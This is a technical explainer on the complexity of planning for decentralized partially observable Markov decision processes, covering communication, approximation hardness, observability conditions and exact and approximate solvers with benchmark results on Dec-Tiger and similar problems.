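When communication is free, a team can plan as if it were a single agent. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that an agent can send its whole observation. Under these conditions, sharing every observation is at least as good as any other communication policy, because agents who have all the observations can work out what each of them would have said under another policy and act as they would have under it.

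If communication is free, the team can plan like one controller that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. The planning problem is then a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete. If the combined observations also reveal the state, the problem is an MDP, which is P-complete. In the room example, free communication raises the average reward from 5.12 to 6.4.

If sending a message carries a penalty, the problem is NEXP-complete again. The penalty can be so large that agents should never communicate, so this class includes every Dec-POMDP without communication. Even when the penalty is small enough for messages to be worth sending, the planner has to decide when each agent should send one and what the others should infer when it doesn't.

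Suppose each message in the room deducts c points from the team's score. If both parties always report what they see, the team averages 6.4 − 2c. If they speak only when their half is blocked, so that silence means "clear", each speaks 20% of the time and the team averages 6.4 − 0.4c. This is better than never speaking as long as c is less than 3.2.

The two robots' planning problem is still NP-complete when they can exchange messages that each reduce the team's reward. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that every exchange reveals the full state, so an agent needs to remember only the last state the team shared, its own part of the current state, and the time. They also proved that if every message reduces the reward by the same amount and the agents' combined observations reveal the state, agents can do as well by sending only their observations as they could with any other language, including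 one with commitments and instructions.

Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, prove that choosing messages is NP-hard, even under otherwise favourable conditions, if an agent's decision to speak can depend on what it has privately seen. They avoid the problem by letting the decision depend only on what all the agents already know. The agents can still share private observations, but silence no longer carries information. In the room, the parties would have to give up points for every report, whatever it contained, so communication would be worthwhile only if each message took less than 0.64 points, instead of 3.2.

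### The common-information method

Many teams share information by a fixed rule, for example by reporting everything after a delay. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a general way to plan for them. It has five steps:

1. Divide what each agent knows into common and private information. The common information is a shared memory that every agent can read and from which nothing is ever deleted. The private information is the agent's current observation and anything else that only it remembers.
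2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared memory. The coordinator can't choose the best actions directly, because it doesn't know what the agents have privately seen. It gives each agent a prescription instead, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might privately know.
3. Treat the coordinator's problem as a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world and all the agents' private information. Its action is a set of prescriptions, one for each agent, and its observation is whatever the agents add to the shared memory.
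4. Solve this POMDP by working backwards from the last step, finding the best prescriptions for each belief the coordinator might have.
5. Remove the coordinator. Its choices depend only on the shared memory, so each agent can work them out and follow its own prescription. The team earns exactly what it would have earned with a real coordinator.

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction in search with two agents who both see a common signal and each see a private one, then each choose between two actions. Each signal has two possible values, so an agent has four situations to plan for and 2^4 = 16 policies. A search through all joint policies compares 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. A coordinator compares only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the common signal, or 32 in total.

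### Two steps in the room

Suppose the floor stays the same for two steps, and after the first step each party sees whether the other pushed. The shared memory starts empty. The coordinator assigns probability 0.64 to both halves being clear, 0.16 to only the north half, 0.16 to only the south half, and 0.04 to neither. It has 16 pairs of prescriptions to choose from and picks the pair that tells each party to push if its own half is clear. That pair is worth 5.12.

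The two actions then enter the shared memory. If both parties pushed, the coordinator concludes that the whole floor is clear and tells them to push again. Otherwise something is in the way, and it tells both to wait. The second step is therefore worth 0.64 × 10 = 6.4, as much as if a ceiling camera showed the whole room. This brings the total to 11.52. No plan can do better, because the team can earn at most 5.12 at the first step and at most 6.4 at any step. If the parties couldn't see each other's actions, the best total would be 10.24.

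The coordinator's problem is a POMDP because the hidden state and the prescriptions are enough to predict what happens next. The floor, the parties' private observations and their prescriptions determine both actions, which in turn determine the reward and what enters the shared memory. So the coordinator can update its belief by Bayes' rule, as the controller did after its ceiling camera failed. The update has to take the prescriptions into account. If the coordinator had told the person to push regardless of what they saw, the push would reveal nothing about the north half.

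The hidden state must include the private observations, because the coordinator can't predict an action without them. The number of possible hidden states can therefore grow from one step to the next. Suppose the light is poor, so that any glance at the floor may be wrong and a second look adds evidence. At the first step there are four possible floors and four combinations of glances, so there are 16 hidden states. If the coordinator tells both parties to wait whatever they see, their actions reveal nothing about their glances. At the second step, each party has made two glances that the other doesn't know about. These four glances have 16 possible combinations, so there are 4 × 16 = 64 hidden states.

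After each party has taken t glances, there can be 4^(t+1) hidden states, which is over four million for t = 10. The number of prescriptions grows even faster. Each party has 4 after one glance, 16 after two, and 2^32, more than four billion, after five. Because of this growth, an exact translation into a POMDP can be much larger than the original problem. In an assistance game with one hidden goal, the human's private information never grows, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could use a coordinator of this kind.

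### How much sharing is enough

Regular sharing stops private information from growing. If the agents report everything after a delay of three steps, their private information never covers more than the last three steps. If they share everything immediately, prescriptions become ordinary actions and the coordinator becomes a central controller. If they share nothing, the coordinator observes nothing and has to fix every prescription in advance, which amounts to choosing the whole joint policy.

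However, the shared history still grows. In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) consider agents that never forget what they have seen or done. They multiply the number of possible shared histories by the number of possible combinations of private histories. At step h, the product is at least (OA)^(h−1), where O is the number of joint observations and A is the number of joint actions. Sharing more information increases the number of possible shared histories but reduces the number of possible combinations of private ones. In the room, where O and A are both 4, the product passes a million at step 6.

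Liu and Zhang deal with this by discarding old shared information. Their method requires informative joint observations, meaning that any two different beliefs about the state lead to measurably different predictions of what the team will observe. A sensor that reports the true state with some fixed probability and a random state otherwise meets this requirement. New observations then gradually make old ones unimportant, so a short window of recent shared history is almost enough.

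The method requires both good information sharing and informative observations, since the problem is PSPACE-hard with only one of them. With both, finding an approximate solution can take quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n). Finding a nearly optimal joint policy requires further conditions, because choosing the best prescriptions for even one step is NP-hard in general.

Liu and Zhang also assume that the coordinator's belief doesn't depend on which policies the agents followed earlier. This holds if the agents share all their observations and actions after one step. It fails in the two-step example, where the coordinator can infer something from a push only because of the rule that produced it.

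Liu and colleagues extend these results to teams that can share more information but incur a penalty for each message. They require that if one agent's actions affect another, the second already knows whatever the first knew. Without this condition, the problem remains PSPACE-hard even when joint observations are informative, because high penalties can keep the team from sharing enough.

In tests on Dectiger, a standard two-agent problem, the learning algorithm earned an average reward of 3.31 over ten steps when the agents shared information only after a one-step delay. The average was 3.69, after deducting penalties, when they could also get reports sooner for a penalty of 0.01 each, and 3.87 when they shared everything immediately without penalty. On a small grid problem, though, immediate sharing without penalty scored only 0.15, compared with 0.73 with the one-step delay. Extra information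 can't lower the best achievable reward, since agents can ignore it, so the learning algorithm must have caused this drop.

### Features and their classes

The table gives the complexity class for finite-horizon planning with two or more agents. "Jointly observable" means that the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state.

| Feature of the problem | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees the whole state | P-complete | Pynadath and Tambe |
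| No agent observes anything | NP-complete | Pynadath and Tambe |
| Free communication, jointly observable | P-complete | Pynadath and Tambe |
| Free communication, part of the state hidden from all | PSPACE-complete | Pynadath and Tambe |
| Costly communication, no other structure | NEXP-complete | Pynadath and Tambe |
| Independent transitions and observations, jointly observable, with or without costly messages | NP-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
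| The same without messages, plus a single goal and equal action costs | P-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Goal states alone | NEXP-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Independent transitions, observations and rewards, each agent sees its own part | P-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Independent rewards alone | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Event-driven interactions | NEXP-complete; in NP if the dependencies are few | Allen and Zilberstein |
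| Interaction only through available actions | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Either information sharing or informative joint observations, but not both | PSPACE-hard | Liu and Zhang |
| Both, under further conditions | Quasi-polynomial time for near-optimal plans | Liu and Zhang |

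## Whether a near-optimal joint plan is easier to find

The NEXP-completeness theorem concerns exactly optimal plans, and hardly anyone needs an assistant to be exactly optimal. A developer might hope to escape the theorem by accepting a slightly worse plan. If V* is the value of the best joint policy and V the value of the one a method finds, there are two common ways to limit the difference:

- An additive guarantee promises V ≥ V* − ε for some fixed error ε.
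- A multiplicative guarantee promises V ≥ c · V*, where the approximation factor c lies between 0 and 1.

In the room with the table, V* is 5.12. An additive error of 0.5 allows any plan worth at least 4.62, and a factor of 0.9 allows any plan worth at least 4.608.

Both guarantees depend on how the rewards are written. Guaranteeing a plan within one point of the best is useful if the team can earn a million points but useless if it can earn only one, so theorists often scale each step's reward to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplicative guarantees need rewards that are never negative. In the tiling game, the best possible score is 0 and failures lose points, so only an exactly optimal plan can meet a multiplicative guarantee, because any fraction of 0 is still 0.

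### Near-optimal plans for the tiling game

When a puzzle has no consistent tiling, the agents may still fail on only one of the n⁴ pairs of cells and average −1/n⁴, as they did on the impossible two-by-two grid. For a grid with side 2^100, 1/n⁴ is 2^−400, so a planner with an additive error of 0.001 could not distinguish such a puzzle from a solvable one.

A near-optimal plan for this game is trivial to find. Both agents name the corner tile t₀ whatever they see. They always agree and they get the corner right, so they can fail only when their cells are neighbours. That happens for 2n(n − 1) of the n⁴ pairs of cells, so the team loses less than 2/n² on average in every puzzle, solvable or not.

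Larger rewards make the gap wider in points. If each failure loses 2n⁴ points, an unsolvable puzzle loses the team at least 2 points on average, so a planner guaranteed to come within 1 point of the optimum would show whether any given puzzle can be solved. The model stays small because 2n⁴ takes only about 4 log₂ n binary digits to write. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011; first published in 2001) uses the same scaling to show that, if rewards are non-negative and have no upper limit, coming within a fixed number of points of the optimum is no easier to guarantee than coming within any chosen percentage of it. But a user would care about the error as a share of what the team can lose, and one point is now a tiny share.

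Playing the game many times does not help either, because the team would need about n⁴ rounds before a bad pair was likely to come up, and n⁴ is exponential in the size of the input.

### Making mistakes show up more often

Proving that rough approximation is hard requires a game in which any flaw in the agents' story causes frequent failures. The 1991 theorem of Babai, Fortnow and Lund about questioning two provers supplies one. Its checker asks for values of a polynomial that encodes the whole story, instead of asking for one detail at a time. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, and two different low-degree polynomials in many variables similarly disagree almost everywhere over a large enough set of numbers. One wrong detail in the story therefore makes the encoding wrong nearly everywhere, so a few random questions expose the error.

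If the claim is true, the provers can always pass. If it is false, the checker can keep their chance of passing below any fixed level, such as 1%. An environment that acts as the checker and gives a reward of 1 for a pass therefore has an optimal value of 1 if the claim is true and less than 0.01 if it is false. A planner with an additive error of 0.4, or one that guaranteed even 2% of the optimum, could determine whether the claim is true.

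The checker in the 1991 theorem can store polynomially many bits, but a Dec-POMDP that lists its states in a table needs 2^m states to store m bits. Translating the theorem to Dec-POMDPs is therefore direct if the model describes states compactly, as combinations of features, but takes more work if it lists them in a full table.

*The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) models teams of agents as provers in such a protocol and concludes that approximation does not lower the complexity bounds for coordination. Goldman and Zilberstein cite this result as showing that even approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP remains in the NEXP range. The 2003 paper's abstract does not specify the type or size of the error, so the two-page paper is a reasonable citation for the claim that approximation is hard in general, but not for any particular percentage.

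### The same problem with one agent

Hardness results for POMDPs have a similar history. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) points out that the original PSPACE-hardness proof covers only exponentially small additive errors when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Later proofs extended the hardness result to constant additive errors.

Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best value of every POMDP with non-negative rewards to within any fixed multiplicative factor above zero. They state the theorem for the value because the policy may be too long to write down.

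The proof starts from a game played on a logical formula with n variables. The agent sets some variables, coin flips set the others, and the agent wins if the formula comes out true. Using a 1992 theorem about interactive proofs, one can turn any problem in PSPACE into a game of this kind in which the agent's best chance of winning is either almost 1 or almost 0.

In the POMDP, the agent plays this game and then has to repeat the values while the formula is checked clause by clause. The POMDP's state can't hold all the values, so it stores only one, chosen at random and hidden from the agent. If the agent contradicts the stored value during the check, it can never earn any more reward.

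A lying agent can still win some rounds it should have lost, so the POMDP repeats the game. With n variables, lying adds at most 2n points in total, however many rounds there are, while honest wins keep adding up. Suppose there are 50 variables and 10,000 rounds, and the chance of winning a round honestly is either above 1 − 2^−10 or below 2^−10. The best policy then earns either more than 9,990 points or less than 110. An algorithm that guaranteed at least 2% of the best value would let us tell the two cases apart, because 2% of 9,990 is already more than 110.

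Restricting the agent to policies that use only the current observation does not restore the guarantee. Lusena and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy of this kind that does at least as well as the average one.

All of this also applies to Dec-POMDPs, because they include POMDPs as a special case. Guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best possible value is possible only for narrower problems. For some tasks that take a single exchange, that fraction is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

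### When observations are informative

Golowich and colleagues showed that informative observations, which Liu and Zhang require for teams, make near-optimal planning much easier for a single agent. To define them exactly, let b and b′ be two beliefs about the state, and let Oᵀb and Oᵀb′ be the probabilities they give to each possible next observation. The POMDP is γ-observable if

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

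for every pair of beliefs, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. A sensor that always reveals the state has γ = 1. If two different beliefs predict exactly the same observations, γ is 0.

Suppose each glance at half the room's floor is right 90% of the time, independently of the other glance. The two parties' combined observations then have γ = 0.64. The person's observations alone have γ = 0, because each observation is equally likely under two beliefs that differ only about the south half.

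If γ is above zero, the planner can keep only the last t actions and observations, treat every state as equally likely before them, and work backwards over all possible windows of this length. Its belief is wrong at first, but each informative observation tends to bring it closer to the correct one. With S states, the expected distance between its belief and the correct one after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ · S. A window whose length grows only logarithmically is therefore enough, and the whole computation takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed γ. For a problem of size n = 1,000, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^301.

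This theorem describes how the work grows, and it can be of little use on a particular problem. In the room with 90% accurate glances, the bound guarantees an expected error below 0.01 only if the window is at least 33 steps long. With four joint actions and four joint observations per step, there are about 5 × 10^39 windows of that length. If the horizon is shorter than 33 steps, the bound doesn't justify forgetting any of the history.

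The error bound is also an average over histories, so it can hold even if the approximate belief is badly wrong after rare runs of observations. For an assistant, those rare histories may include the ones that matter most.

Golowich and colleagues also argued that quasi-polynomial time is close to the best possible, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, which removed the basis for this lower bound. A polynomial-time planner would still be very surprising. An argument for a bound this strong has to turn a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a planning problem of size about 2^√n, so a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c, which is far faster than the new 3-SAT algorithms.

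### A weaker condition that is easier to check

γ can be 0 even when any two states look different. Suppose the room has one camera, which shows a randomly chosen half of the floor at each step. Any two of the four possible floors produce different pictures on average. Now compare two beliefs about the floor. In the first, the halves match, and both are equally likely to be clear or blocked. In the second, exactly one half is clear, and it is equally likely to be either one. Both beliefs lead to the same pictures with the same probabilities, so γ is 0, even though they differ on whether a joint push could ever be safe.

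*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (November 2026) proposes a condition that this camera does satisfy. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if there is a rule for guessing the state from a single observation that is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. When the camera shows one half, guessing the other half by tossing a coin is right with probability 1/2, so ρ = 1/2. Every γ-observable POMDP is decodable with ρ of at least γ²/9, but the converse fails, since the camera is decodable but not γ-observable.

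Over a long enough window, at least one guess was almost certainly right, though the planner can't tell which. If it knew when the last right guess occurred, it could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. Since it doesn't, it keeps the recent history and a probability distribution, rounded to a finite grid, over when that guess occurred. Planning this way takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ρ, even when the correct belief depends on the whole history.

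Decodability is also easier to test, because a linear programme can find the best ρ in polynomial time from the table of observation probabilities, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard. It is always possible to guess each hidden yes-or-no feature by tossing a coin, but with ten features that no sensor picks up, this gives a ρ of only 1/1,024. The exponent in the running time grows with 1/ρ.

### What a team has to share

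These results assume a single controller, so they apply directly to a team only if its members immediately share every observation. Informative observations alone do not make planning easy for a team, since the Dec-MDP version of the tiling game has γ = 1 and is still hard to solve exactly.

Liu and Zhang therefore require regular information sharing as well. But without further conditions, their method finds only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain much by changing its own policy alone. Such an equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy, as when neither agent ever pushes the table.

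One of Liu and Zhang's settings resembles the room because nobody's actions change the floor and the agents report what they saw after a fixed delay. To find a near-optimal team plan, they also assume that the reward is the sum of separate rewards for each agent's action. Under this assumption, a joint push on a clear floor would have to lose 8, since a lone push loses 4 and waiting together earns 0. A joint push actually earns 10, so their result does not apply to the room.

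| Assumption | What it means for a person and a robot | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Their combined observations separate any two beliefs about the state | Measure how often each observation occurs in each state. It fails if there are fewer joint observations than states. |
| Decodability | Someone with both sets of observations could often guess the state | Solve the linear programme on the same measurements |
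| Regular sharing | Each learns what the other saw within a fixed delay | Check whether the shared log lets someone reconstruct both private records after that delay |
| Beliefs that don't depend on past policies | The shared log supports the same conclusions whatever rules produced the actions | Change the rules in simulation and compare the conclusions drawn from identical logs |

An assistance game can easily satisfy the first assumption, because the person knows the goal parameter θ, so the team's combined observations include it. Regular sharing is harder to satisfy, because the person would have to report θ and everything relevant they see. The last assumption fails whenever the robot learns about θ by watching the person act, for the same reason as in the two-step example.

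### Worst cases and typical cases

One could object that all these hardness results concern contrived problems. Lusena and colleagues concede that existing algorithms will be both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs, and claim only that nobody can guarantee this for all of them. In one of the original hardness proofs, as Golowich and colleagues note, the agent gets no observations about the hidden state, which is true of few real agents.

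The objection is a good reason to try planners on real problems, but it does not guarantee that their plans will be near-optimal. A claim that an assistant will be near-optimal on "typical" problems is too vague to assess until someone defines which problems are typical. Golowich and colleagues did this with observability. They identified an unrealistic feature of the hard cases, excluded it, and proved a theorem about the rest. Someone proposing an assistant would have to do the same for a class of problems that includes people who keep some observations to themselves.

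Sometimes a developer can check a single plan without defining a class. A team can never do better than a controller who sees the whole state, and that controller's value is easy to compute because its problem is an MDP. In the room, the controller averages 6.4, so a plan that averages 5.12 in simulation must earn at least 80% of the optimum.

However, a plan can be optimal without passing this check. The two rescuers who lose 20 points for splitting up can average at most 0, while a controller who knew where the victim was would average 10, so the check could not confirm that even their best plan is good.

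## Computing joint plans in practice

Hardness results, including those for approximation, concern the worst case, and people have been writing software to plan for particular Dec-POMDPs for over twenty years. These planning methods take the complete model as input and return a policy for each agent. They differ in how they avoid examining every joint policy and in what they guarantee about the result.

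### The decentralized tiger problem

Researchers usually test a new method first on the decentralized tiger problem, or Dec-Tiger. Two agents face two doors. A tiger is behind one and treasure behind the other, with equal probability. At each step an agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of what the other hears. If anyone opens a door, the sounds at that step are pure noise and the tiger moves to a random door for the next step. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, give the full rules, with these rewards:

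| What the agents do | Team's reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The best plans for short horizons are simple:

| Horizon | Optimal value | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | Listen twice |
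| 3 | 5.19 | Listen twice, then open a door only if both sounds came from the other side |
| 4 | 4.80 | Listen three times, then open a door only if all three sounds came from the other side |

At horizon 2, acting on a single sound would send the agents to different doors 25.5% of the time, for an average total of −14.18. At horizon 3, each agent hears two sounds before the last step. Both sounds place the tiger on the correct side with probability 72.25%, both place it on the wrong side with probability 2.25%, and they disagree with probability 25.5%. An agent whose sounds disagree listens again, which limits the damage if its partner opens a door. The last step then earns 9.19 on average, and the two earlier steps lose 4 together, for a total of 5.19. At horizon 4, a third sound raises the average for the last step to 10.80, but the extra listening step loses another 2, so the total falls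 to 4.80.

The agents have to be more cautious than one agent would be, because the penalty for disagreeing is so large. If each followed the majority of the three sounds it heard, each would pick the right door 94% of the time, but the team's average reward would be only 0.05.

Even this small problem has about 14 million policy trees per agent at horizon 4, and about 2 × 10^14 joint policies.

### Dynamic programming with pruning

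Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein introduced dynamic programming for these problems in 2004. It builds policy trees from the last step backwards:

1. Start with the one-step trees, one for each action.
2. For each agent, build every tree that is one step longer, by choosing a first action and attaching an existing tree to each observation. This is called an exhaustive backup.
3. Calculate what each new tree earns in every state against every tree the partner might use.
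4. Delete dominated trees. A tree is dominated if, for every belief about the state and the partner's tree, some other tree does at least as well. A linear programme can test this. Deleting one agent's trees can make some of the other's dominated, so repeat the test until nothing changes.
5. Go back to step 2 until the trees are long enough, then choose the best pair for the actual starting distribution.

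In Dec-Tiger, the first backup gives each agent 3 × 3² = 27 two-step trees. In 12 of them, the agent opens a door and then chooses its next action based on what it hears. The sound after opening a door is random, so this is like tossing a coin to choose between two actions, and always taking one of the two must be at least as good. Removing these 12 trees leaves 15, so the next backup builds at most 3 × 15² = 675 trees instead of 2,187.

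An optimal joint policy always survives the pruning, so the method is exact. But with two observations each backup roughly squares the number of trees, and pruning rarely removes enough of them. The planner also has to keep trees that are useful only for beliefs the agents could never reach from the actual start.

Computation can be reduced further for large teams of interchangeable agents, because only the number of agents following each tree matters. With 12 agents and 8 trees, there are 50,388 ways to divide the agents among the trees, compared with about 69 billion ways to assign a tree to each named agent. Karabulut and Braun prove that dynamic programming over these counts takes time polynomial in the number of agents if the horizon and the number of agent types are fixed, but the time still grows with the horizon.

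### Multi-agent A* search

A* is a standard search method that extends the most promising partial solution first. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012; first published in 2005), in *MAA*, adapted it to joint policies. Their search works forwards from the start, so it never considers unreachable situations. Each partial joint policy δ covers the first t steps out of T and gets the score

F(δ) = V(δ) + H(δ),

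where V is the exact expected reward from those t steps and H is an estimate of the most the team could earn afterwards. The planner repeatedly takes the partial policy with the highest score and adds its possible extensions to the list. It stops when a complete policy has the highest score. If H is never too low, this policy is optimal, because no unfinished one could overtake it.

The simplest choice for H is the value of the MDP in which every agent sees the state. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 3, two agents who could see the tiger would earn 40 in the last two steps. The estimate is therefore −2 + 40 = 38 if both listen first, and −15 + 40 = 25 if both open the left door first. Since 25 is more than the true optimum of 5.19, the planner can't rule out opening a door blindly without searching further.

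A tighter estimate comes from assuming that the agents learn the state only once, after the first step, and solving the remaining two-step Dec-POMDP exactly. In those two steps, the agents earn 20 for the treasure and then lose 2 by listening, for a total of 18. The two scores drop to 16 and 3, and the planner never has to extend the blind opening. Szer and colleagues call this the recursive version because the search computes its estimates by running itself on shorter problems.

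The main limit is the number of extensions. For the fourth action in Dec-Tiger, each of the two agents has 8 possible histories, so a partial policy has 3^16 extensions, about 43 million. In 2023 Koops and co-authors published RS-MAA* (recursive small-step multi-agent A*), which chooses an action for one history of one agent at a time. This replaces a single choice among 43 million extensions with 16 successive choices among three actions, and the planner can abandon a poor branch after any of them. RS-MAA* also merges histories that support the same conclusions about the state and the partner. If both agents have only listened, the order of the sounds doesn't matter, so 8 histories become 4.

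Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*", give up exactness to reach longer horizons. Their policies depend only on the last few observations, usually up to three, and the planner discards partial policies that have fallen behind. This finds good plans quickly but does not show how close they are to optimal, so a separate search computes an upper bound on the best achievable value.

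### Planning over occupancy states

Dibangoye and co-authors plan as the coordinator does in the common-information method, except that the shared memory is always empty. The planner tracks an occupancy state, a probability distribution over the state of the world and the agents' joint history. After both agents in Dec-Tiger have listened once, the occupancy state has eight entries. For example, "tiger on the left, both heard left" has probability 0.36125, and "tiger on the left, both heard right" has probability 0.01125.

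The planner's action is a joint decision rule, which consists of one prescription for each agent. The rule and the current occupancy state fully determine the next one. The optimal value is also a convex function of the occupancy state, made up of flat pieces, so a value calculated at one occupancy state gives a lower bound at others. The solver FB-HSVI (feature-based heuristic search value iteration) uses this as follows:

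1. Start from the initial occupancy state.
2. Choose a promising joint decision rule and calculate the next occupancy state. Continue to the end of the horizon.
3. Work back along this path, improving an upper and a lower bound on the value at each occupancy state visited.
4. Repeat until the two bounds at the start differ by less than a chosen error ε.

If the procedure finishes, its plan is guaranteed to be within ε of the optimum. But the number of joint histories in an occupancy state can grow exponentially with time, and the number of joint decision rules grows doubly exponentially.

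In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) reduce the second problem by letting the planner choose one agent's rule at a time. The agents still act simultaneously, and the plan loses no value because the planner remembers the first agent's rule when it chooses the second's. Each update then takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, but the planning sequence is longer by a factor equal to the number of agents. Their algorithm converges to a near-optimal plan if it runs for long enough, but it keeps only a lower bound, so a user who stops it after an hour can't tell from the output how close the plan is to optimal.

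### Plans with limited memory

Memory-bounded dynamic programming, introduced by Seuken and Zilberstein in 2007, keeps a fixed number of trees per agent at every step. To choose them, the planner simulates a simple policy from the start to find beliefs that are likely at that step, then keeps the pair of trees that does best for each belief. If each agent keeps three trees in Dec-Tiger, every backup builds 27 per agent, so the work grows only in proportion to the horizon. The method doesn't guarantee a limit on how much value is lost by discarding the other trees.

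For an infinite horizon, a tree would have to be infinitely tall. A finite-state controller avoids this by giving the agent a fixed set of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, or probabilities for several actions, and each observation determines the next node. In Dec-Tiger, for example, five nodes are enough for an agent that keeps listening until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then opens the opposite door and starts again.

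Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014; first published in 2009), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find controllers that come within any chosen error ε of the optimum when later rewards are discounted. Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate the value of the current controllers by solving a set of linear equations.
2. Add a node to each agent's controller for every combination of an action and a next node for each observation.
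3. Remove nodes that a mixture of other nodes can replace without loss, and improve the remaining ones where possible. Both can be done with linear programmes.
4. Stop after round t if β^(t+1) · R / (1 − β) ≤ ε, where β is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward or loss in one step.

After t rounds the controllers are at least as good as the best t-step plan, and the stopping rule ensures that all later steps together are worth at most ε. The guarantee is hard to reach in practice. For Dec-Tiger with a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 1 point, the rule requires 65 rounds. Without step 3, a controller that starts with one node has 4 after the first round, 52 after the second, 8,164 after the third and about 200 million after the fourth. Bernstein and colleagues say that their algorithm will usually run out of resources before it meets the stopping rule, and they offer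 a heuristic version without the guarantee.

The agents can also observe a shared random signal, which contains no information about the world but helps them coordinate. The signal can make up for a lack of memory, though larger controllers can always achieve at least the same value without it.

A quicker approach fixes the size of each agent's memory and improves one agent's policy at a time, holding the others fixed. The team's reward never goes down, but the search can stop at a poor plan that no agent can improve alone. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives an example in which two agents earn 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 otherwise. If each starts by choosing A 90% of the time, each agent's best response is to always choose A, so the search stops with the team earning 2.

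Their algorithm starts by maximizing (1/λ) log E[e^(λX)] instead of the average reward E[X]. This gives extra weight to large rewards, so an agent will try B even though its partner rarely does. The algorithm then gradually reduces λ to zero, which restores the ordinary objective. At each update, it also moves each policy only part of the way toward the new one. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and the memory, but guarantees only a locally optimal plan. On the box-pushing benchmark at horizon 100, the full method scored 2,352 with two memory states per agent, compared with 753 without the two modifications.

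### Learning in simulation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning replaces the calculation over histories with trial and error. In the usual approach, called centralized training with decentralized execution, a simulator runs the agents' current policies many times. The learning algorithm can use everything that happened in these runs, including the hidden state and all the agents' observations, to estimate which actions helped the team, and it adjusts each policy towards those actions. Each policy takes only its own agent's observations as input, so the agents can still follow their policies after training, when the extra information is gone.

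This approach scales furthest, because it needs only a simulator and can store a policy in a neural network instead of a table of histories. AssistanceZero, which trains an assistant in Minecraft, also learns in simulation, but with a fixed model of the human. Learning in simulation is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, and a team that has settled into a poor convention may not improve with more training.

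Peralez and colleagues compared their planner with two basic learning algorithms, advantage actor-critic and independent Q-learning, giving each an hour on one processor core. On Dec-Tiger at horizon 100, the learners scored −185 and −165 and the planner 170.91. A team that only listened would score −200. On the recycling benchmark, where two robots collect cans and rarely need each other, the learners scored 308.40 and 308.72 and the planner 308.79. Both learning algorithms date from the 1990s, so these results are weak evidence about the best current ones, but they show that learning can work well on one problem and fail on another of similar size.

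### How far the solvers reach

Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, ran RS-MAA*, which they describe as the leading exact solver, on a 12-core desktop computer with limits of 20 minutes and 16 GB of memory. All these problems have two agents:

| Problem | States | Longest horizon solved in the tests | Optimal value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
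| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 10 | 15.18 | 271 seconds |
| Firefighting | 432 | 5 | −7.07 | 29 seconds |
| Box pushing | 100 | 4 | 98.59 | 18 seconds |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 6 | 18.62 | 4 seconds |

Running times can rise suddenly. Dec-Tiger took 1 second at horizon 8, 6 seconds at horizon 9 and 271 seconds at horizon 10. Box pushing ran out of memory at horizon 5. The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The Mars problem has 128 times as many states as Dec-Tiger, but it took less time at horizon 6 than Dec-Tiger took at horizon 9.

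Methods that don't have to prove optimality reach much longer horizons. The next table gives the best values reported at horizon 100, along with the best upper bounds that Koops and colleagues list:

| Problem | Koops and colleagues | Peralez and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 170.9 | 170.9 | 152.0 | 206.4 |
| Box pushing | 2,433.5 | 2,366.2 | 2,421.3 | 2,453.4 |
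| Mars rovers | 244.0 | 255.2 | 253.9 | 265.7 |

Koops and colleagues tried three fast settings on box pushing, which took 9 seconds in total, and three high-quality settings, which took 401 seconds. Peralez and colleagues allowed an hour per problem. They also planned for larger teams at horizon 10, with up to five agents in Dec-Tiger and seven in the recycling problem.

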